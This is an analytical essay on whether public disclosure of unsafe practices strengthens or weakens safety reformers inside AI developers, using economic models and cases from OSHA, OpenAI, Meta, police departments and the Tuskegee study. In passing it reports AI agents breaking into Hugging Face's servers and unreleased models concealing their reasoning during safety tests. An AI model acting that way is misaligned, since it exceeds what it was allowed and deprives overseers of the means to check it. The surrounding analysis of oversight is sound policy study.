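# How public disclosure of unsafe practices affects internal safety reformers at AI developers

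## Disclosure, internal reformers and how an effect would show

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to test those systems for danger, write the rules for their release and argue against practices that look unsafe. Some spend months trying to change a single practice from inside, such as a testing period too short to find serious faults. Sometimes the practice then becomes public because a journalist obtains a document, an employee speaks out, an outside body publishes its findings, or the company has to admit to an accident. Employees who stay and keep pressing for safety may then gain influence, lose it, or lose their jobs. There is less evidence about which of these to expect than the fame of the best-known cases suggests.

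An internal reformer is an employee who tries to change the organisation's safety practices while remaining in it. The reformers discussed here work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* also covers people who report a dangerous but lawful action, and people who go only to their own managers or only to the press. Many reformers never make such reports, and instead argue over test plans, draft policies and attend meetings.

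The distinction matters because disclosure can have quite different consequences for the person who discloses and the colleagues who stay. On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's newest model, Astra. No source has come forward. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company's leak inquiry led to three safety researchers, who deny being the source, and that OpenAI soon dismissed them for reasons the two sides dispute.

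Research has mostly focused on whistleblowers themselves. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, across 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern, from exclusion to dismissal. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. The ranges reflect cases with missing information. Beri and Baker also gathered data on the whistleblowers' colleagues, the group this section is concerned with, but did not release the fields that dealt only with colleagues because the entries were too sparse and imprecise.

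### Kinds of disclosure

Disclosure means making public a practice or event that the company had not published. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), outsiders learn most of what they know about developers' practices from what developers choose to release, and from employees or other parties only in unusual circumstances.

Insiders can disclose unsafe practices through anonymous leaks or under their own names. In a November 2026 leak, more than two dozen sources told the news outlet Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of which had concealed their reasoning during safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, used his own name. He took his worries about violent output from the company's image generator first to his employer, then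 to regulators and the public. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists him as still working at Microsoft.

An outside investigation usually needs the company's consent, because the company holds the records. METR is a non-profit third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that a developer lets examine its models, records or safety practices. In late August 2026 it published a detailed report on how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

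The same break-in also led to something close to a forced admission, in which a company confirms what others already know or will soon find out. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the chronology in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI made this finding public in July, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

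How a disclosure happens probably matters to reformers as much as what it reveals. A leak casts suspicion on everyone who had access to the information, and reformers tend to be among the first suspected because they have already complained. A forced admission implicates nobody on the safety staff. An investigation gives reformers a documented record to cite, but anyone who worked with the investigators may be held responsible for what they learned.

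### A reformer's position

Whether a reformer has become stronger or weaker depends on five things that can change independently. One is access to information, because an employee who cannot see test results can hardly say that they are bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes a developer's framework that lets any employee request a summary of test results and of an internal safety group's recommendations, except where the material is highly sensitive.

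Another is a hearing from decision-makers. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, helped write a proposal in August 2026 that developers should avoid designs that hide a model's written reasoning from people, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. That was a good hearing, but it did not give him formal authority, which is the power to decide. A safety team has formal authority over a release date if its refusal moves the date, but only a hearing if all it can do is comment.

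Protection from retaliation is a separate matter. The framework with the generous rule on test summaries also lets any employee raise concerns about violations, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. This gap can have a chilling effect, in which employees who have never complained stay silent because they fear being treated as a colleague was.

The last item on the list is support among colleagues. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Several hundred signatures are harder for a manager to attribute to temperament than one researcher's objection, but the signatories still don't make the decision.

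### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for a dissatisfied employee's choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving. Hirschman describes voice in *Exit, Voice, and the State* as complaining while remaining a member or customer, in the hope of improving matters. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's example of declining public schools. The richer families move their children to private schools, and the parents who remain attend board meetings without the influential neighbours who might have made the board listen.

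*Employee Voice Before Hirschman* points out that Hirschman built his formal theory around consumers. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff extended it to workers in 1984. The extension suits AI companies fairly well, because Hirschman (1994) wrote that voice is "fatally weakened" when the most valuable members leave, and skilled AI researchers have many other places to work. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues and co-founded Anthropic the following year, as Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* summarises. Whatever its effect on safety elsewhere, their departure removed senior people from OpenAI's internal arguments.

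Exit and voice can also overlap. Hirschman remarked that people who make a show of leaving come close to using voice. In a recent example from the AI industry, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a widely read warning about human extinction. A resignation like his may help the colleagues who stay by drawing attention to their cause, but it also leaves them with one fewer ally inside the company.

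Reformers who rely on voice alone often fail, partly because of the personal sacrifice involved. Hirschman originally assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice, apart from the pull of loyalty, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He later limited this reasoning to normal times, after the American protests of 1970 reminded him how readily people will take up voice. An employee who objects to a launch risks losing promotion and goodwill, but if the objection succeeds, everyone the launch would have endangered benefits.

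A little notation makes the problem plain. Let *c* be what speaking up costs the employee, *p* the amount by which it raises the chance of a change, *B* the value of that change to everyone together, and *s* the employee's own small share of it. A purely self-interested employee speaks only if

*p* × *s* × *B* > *c*.

When millions of people share the benefit, *s* is close to zero, so the inequality almost never holds, even when *p* × *B* is far larger than *c*.

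People are not purely self-interested. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied acted partly on moral grounds, which amounts to counting other people's share of the benefit as well as their own. But moral motives do not raise *p*. At least 40% of the same group had doubted that anyone would act on their report, even though the group included only people who went on to report.

In AI companies, *p* is low because outsiders cannot check the reformer's claims. Company security keeps them from seeing the test results or the model itself. A customer, regulator or journalist who hears that testing was inadequate cannot tell a sound warning from an office quarrel, so executives lose little by ignoring the warning. Disclosure can raise *p* by giving outsiders something to examine, but it can also raise *c* if the company responds by hunting for disloyal staff. Theory alone cannot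 show which effect is larger.

### Three obstacles to measurement

Collected cases of exposure are a biased guide to how internal reformers fare, because people remember the disclosures that led to something, such as a resignation, a new law or a product withdrawal. AIWI reports "company impact" in 100% of its named cases, which reflects how cases come to be collected more than what disclosure usually achieves. Beri and Baker acknowledge the same weakness in their own sample, which contains only whistleblowers who got their information out and made a difference, and leans towards famous ones. A complete dataset would also include reports that had no effect on the wrongdoing and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but both usually stay out of public view.

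Influential reformers may also make disclosure more likely, rather than gain their influence from it. A company with strong reformers may leak more because its safety staff write candid memos, know outside researchers and expect to be heard. If reformers there do well after an exposure, they may already have been strong before it. In the case of the METR investigation, Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, says he pressed internally for METR to have more access. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry and put him on the team that worked with METR. Reformers' standing inside the company was therefore plausibly one of the causes of the disclosure.

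The bias can equally run in the opposite direction. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last one outside it, which is consistent with people giving up on internal channels. If leaks come mainly from companies that ignore their safety staff, reformers will appear to fare badly at exposed companies even if exposure helps them.

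The hardest obstacle to isolating the effect of disclosure seems to be that it tends to coincide with accidents, lawsuits, elections or financial trouble, any of which could change a company's behaviour on its own. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published its report, The Information ran its story and Coxon resigned. In September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access. It is hard to tell which event led to these concessions, since the attack alone might have frightened executives into them even if the public had never heard of it.

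Events also overlapped in the autumn, so any later change at OpenAI or Anthropic could have several causes. On October 31, three days before the American midterm elections, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the day Axios published its account of dangerous unreleased models.

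### What a good comparison would look like

A convincing study would identify, before the disclosure, everyone at the company who was pressing for a particular change, and would follow all of them, including those who later left or lost their jobs. Counting only the reformers still in post a year later would make the disclosure look less harmful to reformers than it was. The study would record the five parts of their position separately, since an employee might gain a hearing with the board in the same month as losing access to test results. It would also check whether the practice itself changed, because companies can respond with symbolic compliance, adopting a policy, office or committee that leaves the practice as it was. A new title is likewise weak evidence, on its own, that a reformer has achieved anything.

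A study would then need a second company with a similar practice and similar reformers but no disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety objections delayed one release in ten at both companies before the disclosure, and afterwards delayed four in ten at the exposed company and three in ten at the other. The rate rose by three in ten at the exposed company, but two of those three would probably have come anyway, from new regulation or better tests, so the estimated effect of disclosure is one in ten. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the rate would have changed by the same amount at both companies without the disclosure.

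The assumption that disclosure at one firm leaves the comparison firms unaffected is hard to meet in AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they watch one another closely. They may also share a reputation, meaning that the public judges every firm in the industry by the conduct of the worst. If a scandal at one developer makes its rival listen to its own safety staff, comparing the two will understate the effect of disclosure. Repeated exposure causes a similar problem when comparing the same organisation over time. At least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's cases involved organisations with earlier whistleblowers, so the "before" period often came after previous whistleblowing.

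The most useful cases would be disclosures whose timing was unrelated to the reformers' strength or to a recent accident, such as when a court unseals old documents on its own schedule or someone publishes a file by mistake. These cases are rare, so much of the best available evidence comes from older industries, including policing, medicine, spaceflight and nuclear power, where researchers have had longer to observe what happened after a disclosure.

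Public disclosure of unsafe practices could help internal reformers by making it harder for executives to leave those practices in place, pushing executives to create safety posts with real authority, bringing reformers allies from outside, and showing employees how many of their colleagues agree with them. It could also lead developers to become more secretive and dismiss employees, who have uneven legal protection. Competition between developers may cancel any gains unless rivals adopt common standards.

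## How exposure raises the cost of leaving a practice unchanged

An internal reformer who asks for a safeguard is usually asking the company to spend time or money now to avoid a loss that may never come. Executives can fully agree with the reformer about the danger and still refuse, because they expect to save more by skipping the safeguard than they stand to lose. Disclosure can reverse that calculation, even if the executives already knew everything it revealed.

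### A model of the decision

Suppose that a company cares only about money, and that it adopts a safeguard when

*c* < *p* × *L*.

Here *c* is what the safeguard costs the company, rather than what an employee loses by speaking up. *p* is the chance that omitting the safeguard leads to a loss, and *L* is the size of that loss. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. If the safeguard costs $10 million, the possible loss is $200 million and *p* is 2%, the expected loss is $4 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the reformer's proposal fails. If exposure raises *p* to 10%, the expected loss rises to $20 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, and the same proposal succeeds.

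Disclosure can raise *p* fivefold even if the technology becomes no more dangerous. Suppose the missing safeguard has a 10% chance of causing an accident, but outsiders would trace the accident to the omission only one time in five. The company would then be held responsible in 2% of cases. Once everyone knows about the omission, outsiders will trace any accident to it, and that figure rises to 10%. The reformer could have correctly estimated the risk of an accident at 10% all along, but before the disclosure most of that risk fell on other people.

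With these figures, the company adopts the safeguard only when *p* exceeds 5%, so a minor story that raised *p* to 4% would not change its decision. Exposure may also raise *L*, since courts and customers are likely to judge a harm more harshly if the company had been publicly warned of it. But if *p* stayed at 2%, *L* would have to exceed $500 million before the safeguard paid for itself.

The model leaves out conscience, embarrassment and disagreement among executives. It implies that publicity should work best where someone can penalize the company, and that a company is more likely to make cheap changes than expensive ones.

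### Evidence from other industries

The best measurement of how publicity affects safety comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with large fines for safety violations. The threshold was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in others. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but never announced the threshold, so managers had no reason to aim just below it. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used the threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer.

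A plant fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but it is far more likely to appear in the newspaper. Comparing outcomes on either side of such a cutoff is called regression discontinuity, and it comes close to a random experiment. Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, whose managers had probably seen the story.

In Johnson's 2017 draft, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because OSHA's regional offices followed the rule loosely. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections of the neighbours if the original fine had been just above the threshold. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, which is 73% below the average of 2.36 without one. The drop appeared within six months and lasted at least three years. Serious accidents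 also fell, though that estimate is barely statistically significant.

These effects are surprisingly large. They imply that a story about a neighbour's fine improves a plant's compliance more than inspecting the plant itself. Johnson's 2022 slides report a smaller effect over a wider area, with workplaces within 50 kilometres improving about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. But that area contains many workplaces, and the published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft, which counted only neighbours within 5 kilometres, put the number at 40 or more.

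The evidence is weaker for the exposed plant, which is the closer parallel to an AI company after a leak. An early version, Johnson (2014), found improvements there, but most were not statistically significant. The 2017 draft found large improvements but called them only suggestive because the sample was small. Every plant in this comparison had also just been inspected and heavily fined, which may have reduced the additional effect of publicity.

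Johnson's result about workers is the most relevant to internal reformers. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces where unions were strong, but to no improvement where they were weak. He found the same split when he compared states that let workers in unionised workplaces decline to pay union dues, which weakens unions, with states that do not. His explanation is that employers expect workers to use bad news to demand safer conditions or higher pay, or to quit. Places with strong unions also differ politically from other places, so unions may not be the whole cause. Still, the pattern suggests that managers respond to bad news when someone who reads it can raise the employer's costs.

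Violations that the press release didn't name fell at least as much as those it did, which suggests that managers wanted to avoid similar publicity over any violation. Johnson also considered whether managers had simply learned from the release which rules OSHA was enforcing, but in that case the named violations should have fallen most.

Johnson's cases began with government inspectors. The nearest equivalent for accusations by employees is *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010), which covers 218 cases of alleged financial wrongdoing between 1989 and 2004. In the five days around the news, the accused firm's shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and by 7.3% if the firm was accused of manipulating its earnings. For a company worth $10 billion, a 2.8% fall is $280 million, which is more than *L* in the example above.

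After press coverage of accusations against them, firms improved several aspects of their governance compared with the year before and with similar firms that had faced no accusation. Firms whose employees had complained to OSHA, which also handles some complaints from financial whistleblowers, showed no such improvement if the allegations did not circulate widely. This is close to a direct comparison of public and quiet complaints, and it suggests that public ones are more effective. But if journalists chose to cover the gravest and best-documented accusations, the firms in the newspapers had more to fix in the first place, and they also faced more lawsuits from shareholders. Better governance is also only indirect evidence that a practice improved, and even weaker evidence that the employees who had complained gained a stronger position.

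### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements show the mechanism working quickly. People who left the company had to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused to sign could lose vested equity they had already earned. The agreements therefore gave the people best placed to describe a dangerous practice a financial reason to keep quiet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He first made his decision public on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

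On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2024). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never used the threat and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave a slightly different account in a message to employees, which also leaked. He wrote that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier (quoted by the blogger Hasnain from Vox's second story).

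That second story, published on May 22, was based on leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that made former employees' equity depend on their silence. One letter gave people 60 days to sign a release or lose their stake. After one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, the company stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI told Vox that it was rewriting its exit papers and releasing former employees from the harshest obligations.

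OpenAI abandoned a provision that had lasted five years in about a week. Since someone at the company had already noticed it, OpenAI might have fixed it without Vox's reporting. But by Kwon's account the company had known for a month, and it made public commitments only after the stories ran. Exposure probably determined the timing, and the second leak probably determined how far the company went, because an apology had been enough for the first few days.

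The model may explain why this was an easy case. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by deleting a clause it says it never used, so *c* was tiny. The possible loss from keeping it was large, because the clause threatened the savings of employees the company depended on. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they are hard to replace and have other offers, so their position is somewhat like that of the workers in Johnson's strong-union areas.

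It is harder to say how complete the repair was. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. AIWI adds that only five have publicly confirmed their release. Most people have no reason to announce this, so the low number is weak evidence of how many are still bound.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had put the practice in writing in a 200-page internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out for staff which chatbot replies were acceptable. One passage, quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, described it as "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules also let the chatbots generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let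 bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the story's source was an anonymous Meta employee, and the company's legal staff, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved the document. After Reuters put questions to Meta in early August 2025, the company confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Reuters published the story on August 14, so Meta made the change before the public knew about the document. In the model, *p* rises as soon as executives learn that outsiders will find out.

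Publication then drew in officials who could impose losses on the company. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, the Senate opened an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry. Two weeks after the story, Meta went further and stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to chatbot characters meant for education and creativity. A spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

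The Meta case is good evidence that exposure can change a practice, but poor evidence that it strengthens reformers. It is not clear whether anyone at Meta had argued against the rule beforehand, and the chief ethicist supported it. When a reporter calls, lawyers and press officers can quickly delete a paragraph without consulting an employee who had objected to it.

### What changed in AIWI's cases

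AIWI's 2026 collection allows a rough check on whether these two cases are typical. It covers six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous disclosures, chosen from more than 70 cases. AIWI reports some company-level change after each of the six named disclosures, but the kinds of change varied widely.

| Whistleblower and company | Change that AIWI reports | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Scrutiny of the exit agreements, which OpenAI then revised | Repaired practice |
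| Jack Poulson, Google | End of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China | Repaired practice |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Recall of 2 million vehicles, and federal investigations | Repaired practice |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Updated safety features in an image generator that stayed on sale | Repaired practice, in part |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Influence on the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act | New rule, imposed by law |
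| Timnit Gebru, Google | Creation of a responsible AI unit | Possibly more power for reformers |

Four of the six changes repaired the practice in question. Only the last might have given internal reformers more power, and it came after Google had blocked Gebru's research on AI ethics and pushed her out. Any gain went to the people who joined or stayed. Of the six whistleblowers, only Jones still works for the company he criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

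The anonymous disclosures look much less successful. In AIWI's list of what each of the 16 stories led to, only the story on Meta's chatbot rules clearly led the company to revise the practice it exposed. The rest brought hostile coverage, letters from politicians or official investigations. Some were also expensive for the company. After employees described disorder at Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced antisemitic posts, the company lost a federal contract and Turkey blocked Grok. Such losses may still lead companies to fix their practices later.

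These cases do not show that disclosures work only when the source is named. The named cases had up to a decade to produce results, while the anonymous disclosures all date from March 2025 to February 2026. Several anonymous stories also concerned problems that a safety reformer could hardly fix, such as delays in building data centres.

Changes in all six cases also do not show how often disclosure works, because collections like this one tend to include disclosures that led to something. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm what had caused the changes. It credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing legislation, including California's law on AI whistleblowers, but says elsewhere that the direct link is unknown.

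### Where the mechanism breaks

In one of AIWI's anonymous cases, from April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Testers had once found dangerous capabilities two months into a six-month period, and some tests now covered earlier versions of a model rather than the one the company released. METR, the third-party evaluator, corroborated the account, and members of Congress took an interest. AIWI lists no return to longer tests. Months of testing delay every release, and a developer can lose customers during a delay if its rivals do not wait. A story may therefore raise *p* enough to make a developer remove a contract clause, but not nearly enough to make it change its release schedule.

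A company may also repair only what the public has seen. In Johnson's study, violations that no press release had mentioned fell as well, probably because an OSHA inspector who visits a plant can find any of them. Nobody has a comparable right to inspect an AI company for unsafe practices in general, so a leak about one practice makes that practice harder to keep, but not necessarily the company's other unsafe practices. OpenAI gave up its exit terms in May 2024, but by August nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months, according to an estimate by Kokotajlo reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). The new terms made it safer to criticise OpenAI after leaving, but they did not help an employee who wanted more time for testing.

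Attention also fades, which matters most for safeguards that cost money every year. Suppose the $10 million in the example is an annual cost and the risk of an accident stays at 10% a year. Keeping the safeguard then pays only while outsiders have at least an even chance of connecting an accident with its absence. As they forget, the company has more reason to drop the safeguard. Leaving a clause deleted, by contrast, costs nothing. Johnson found effects that lasted three years, but OSHA was issuing new press releases throughout that time. Reuters similarly kept reporting on Meta. In November 2025 it reported that the company had expected 10% of its 2024 revenue to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured its reporters for this work (*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Few AI companies face months of coverage by a reporter who has their internal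 documents.

Symbolic compliance may be the hardest failure to detect, because it can be the cheapest response available. In the earlier example, doing nothing after exposure has an expected cost of $20 million, and the safeguard costs $10 million. A third option is a $1 million package of new principles and a committee that leaves the practice unchanged. If the announcement reassures enough people, only 40% of accidents would be traced to the missing safeguard, and the expected loss would fall to $8 million. The total would then be $9 million, so a company that cares only about money would choose the package over the safeguard.

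The committee loses its advantage if outsiders can check whether the safeguard exists. Internal reformers often can check, at least where they have access to test results, but they cannot tell the public without becoming whistleblowers. A reformer who persuades the company to adopt a new policy in the weeks after a scandal may therefore have to argue again a year later to get the policy followed, when fewer outsiders are watching.

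## How exposure gives reformers posts and authority

A safeguard that a company adopts after a scandal is more likely to last if someone who wants it has the power to enforce it. Disclosure can give reformers that power. The managers who defended the exposed practice lose credibility, and some lose their jobs. Whoever remains in charge needs people who can fix the practice and whom outsiders will trust to do so. Employees who had already criticised it are obvious candidates, because their old memos show that they saw the problem and their rejected proposals are ready to use.

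This sequence can stop at any stage. A company can dismiss a manager and appoint a successor with the same views, or adopt a critic's proposal but exclude the critic from carrying it out.

How much authority reformers gain, and how long it lasts, also depends on what changes the leaders make. If they only replace a manager, the new one may have plenty of authority, but a successor can undo everything the new manager does. If they create a body that can veto decisions, its members can stop a dangerous plan that every executive supports, and the veto can outlast the people who first held it. An advisory body only lets reformers give their views, and may amount to symbolic compliance.

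### Police departments after corruption scandals

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman studied this process in *Scandal and Reform* (1978). He compared four American police departments that had each appointed a new chief to clean up after a corruption scandal: Oakland (1955), New York City (1970), the small city of Newburgh, New York (1972), and a Midwestern city (1974) that he called "Central City" because he had promised it anonymity. The departments ranged in size from 70 officers to about 30,000.

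Nobody can count bribes reliably, so Sherman measured how organised the corruption was. For example, a brothel's regular payments to a whole vice squad are more organised than one driver's bribe to one officer. *Controlling Police Corruption* (Sherman, 1978), a summary of the same research, describes eight yearly indicators, including the share of corrupt arrangements that involved more than one officer and the highest rank that corruption had reportedly reached.

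By this measure, corruption became less organised in all four cities after the scandal. But Central City had changed none of its controls after an earlier scandal in the 1960s. Corruption there became much less organised at first but returned to its old level within about two years. In New York and Oakland, where new chiefs rebuilt the controls, the decline continued beyond the first year. The decline in Oakland had lasted more than twenty years when Sherman wrote.

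The chiefs in New York and Oakland looked for ongoing corruption. Their investigators watched places where bribes were likely and staged opportunities for officers to steal. When a sergeant refused to investigate a complaint against a patrolman, the Oakland chief punished the sergeant as severely as the patrolman. Central City's chief, by contrast, mostly pursued accusations the scandal had already produced. Newburgh's results are harder to interpret because courts had convicted 23% of its officers, which alone may explain the improvement.

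According to Gary Marx's review of the book, another of Sherman's conditions for lasting reform was that a new "dominant coalition" took control of the department. A scandal may remove the chief, but a new chief can probably change little if the old commanders remain.

The New York case began with two police officers who had spent years trying to get their department to act against corruption. Frank Serpico, a plainclothes officer, refused his share of the payments that gamblers made to his unit. He and David Durk, a fellow officer with contacts in city government, reported the payments to senior police officers, the city's investigations commissioner and an aide to Mayor John Lindsay, with little result. They then went to *The New York Times*, which put the story on its front page in April 1970. Lindsay soon appointed a commission of inquiry under the lawyer Whitman Knapp. The police commissioner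 resigned that autumn, and Lindsay replaced him with Patrick Murphy, a former New York officer who had since run police departments in other cities.

Within three years, 90% of the officers ranked captain or above had left, largely because Murphy pressed them to retire and had the legal power to demote them. He made the remaining commanders responsible for looking for corruption among their own subordinates. Under Murphy, the department went from one internal investigator for every 533 line officers to one for every 64, or from fewer than 60 investigators to more than 450 in a force of 30,000. He also ended some rules that had encouraged corruption. For example, detectives had been paying their own expenses and waiting months for partial repayment, which pushed them to make up the difference illegally, so Murphy gave them $100 in advance each month.

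Honest officers also seem to have gained a stronger position. Historically they had not reported corrupt colleagues, but Sherman found that this clearly changed in New York under Murphy. This is the best sign in the study that a scandal can strengthen ordinary reformers. It suggests that officers had begun to expect the department to act on their reports, although it had also recruited some of them to inform on their colleagues.

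Serpico and Durk gained much less. A suspect shot Serpico in the face during a drug raid in February 1971. The department later made him a detective, but he retired in 1972. Durk stayed into the 1980s but never led the department's work against corruption. That authority went to Murphy, who had taken no part in their campaign. Serpico and Durk had also wanted investigators independent of the police, and here they had more success. The Knapp Commission recommended a special prosecutor for police corruption, and the state created the post in 1972.

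The reforms eventually weakened. The state closed the special prosecutor's office in 1990, and in 1994 another commission, led by former judge Milton Mollen, reported that the department had let its internal controls decay. The commission found small groups of officers robbing and protecting drug dealers. This is consistent with Sherman's conclusion that preventive controls work as long as a department maintains them. It also shows that a reforming chief's authority can fade after the chief leaves.

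Sherman's evidence has clear limits. He chose the four departments largely because they gave him access and had the records he needed. Murphy had employed him as a staff aide during the New York reforms. Marx thought the data too thin for the statistical analysis that fills almost a third of the book. Sherman raised the possibility that a decline in organised corruption may mean officers have started taking bribes alone. He treated his findings as hypotheses, and the contrast between Central City's two-year recovery and Oakland's twenty-year decline rests on two departments.

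### The Tuskegee study and the review board's veto

In one case from medical research, exposure led to a lasting power of veto, although again the man who had complained did not receive it. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed without treatment. Its doctors deceived the men about their illness and kept withholding treatment after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The Service published results in medical journals, so the study was never secret within the profession. Irwin Schatz, a Detroit physician, read one of the papers and wrote to the researchers in protest in 1965, but received no answer.

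Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Service in San Francisco, heard about the study from colleagues. In 1966 he wrote to the head of the responsible division. The next year officials summoned him to Atlanta, where one of them berated him. He left for law school and wrote again in 1968. This time the Centers for Disease Control, the part of the Service that then ran the study, convened a panel made up almost entirely of doctors. In February 1969 the panel advised continuing the study, with one member opposed.

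Buxtun had therefore received what looked like a serious hearing. But the panel could only advise. It consulted mainly people who shared the researchers' assumptions, and the men in the study had no say.

In 1972 Buxtun gave his documents to an Associated Press journalist, whose colleague Jean Heller published the story on July 25. The government appointed an outside panel within weeks. In October the panel advised ending the study, and officials ended it in November. After the story appeared, Buxtun's superiors had to defend the study to people outside their profession. New information can hardly explain the change, because Buxtun had told them most of what the story reported six years earlier.

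Two years later, after Senate hearings at which Buxtun testified, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974. It required institutions that wanted federal money for research on people to set up review boards. Under later federal rules, researchers cannot start a covered study without the board's approval, and the board can suspend one under way. An institution's managers may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected, even if the study would be lucrative.

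The idea of such boards already existed, and Tuskegee was only one of the scandals that led to them. In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesia, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. "Ethics and Clinical Research" described 22 studies, not including Tuskegee, in which researchers had put patients at risk, usually without properly informing them. Most of the studies came from leading institutions. They were already published or otherwise documented, but Beecher's collection of them provided evidence that the problem was general.

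Beecher's position was much safer than Buxtun's. He was a senior professor writing in his profession's leading journal, he left out the researchers' names, and he kept his post. Leaving out the names also gave the researchers' institutions little reason to replace anyone. Beecher did not ask for a veto either, because he thought a conscientious investigator protected patients better than any committee.

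In February 1966, four months before Beecher's paper appeared, the Public Health Service began requiring committee review of research it funded through grants. Beecher had been speaking publicly about the problem since 1965, so he may still have influenced the policy. But the rule did not cover the Tuskegee study, which the Service ran itself. When the Tuskegee scandal broke in 1972, reformers could point to committee review as a working model that Congress only had to strengthen and extend. Without that model, Congress might have settled for a statement of principles.

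No internal critic in this case moved straight into a position of power. The nearest example is Bill Jenkins, a Black statistician in the Public Health Service who tried to publicise the study in the late 1960s. He later joined the Centers for Disease Control and managed the programme that provided medical care to the survivors. The boards help reformers more generally, since a nurse or junior researcher who objects to a study can now approach a body that can stop it. However, most board members usually work for the same institution as the researchers they review, which may make them reluctant to stop a study.

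### Two engineers after Challenger

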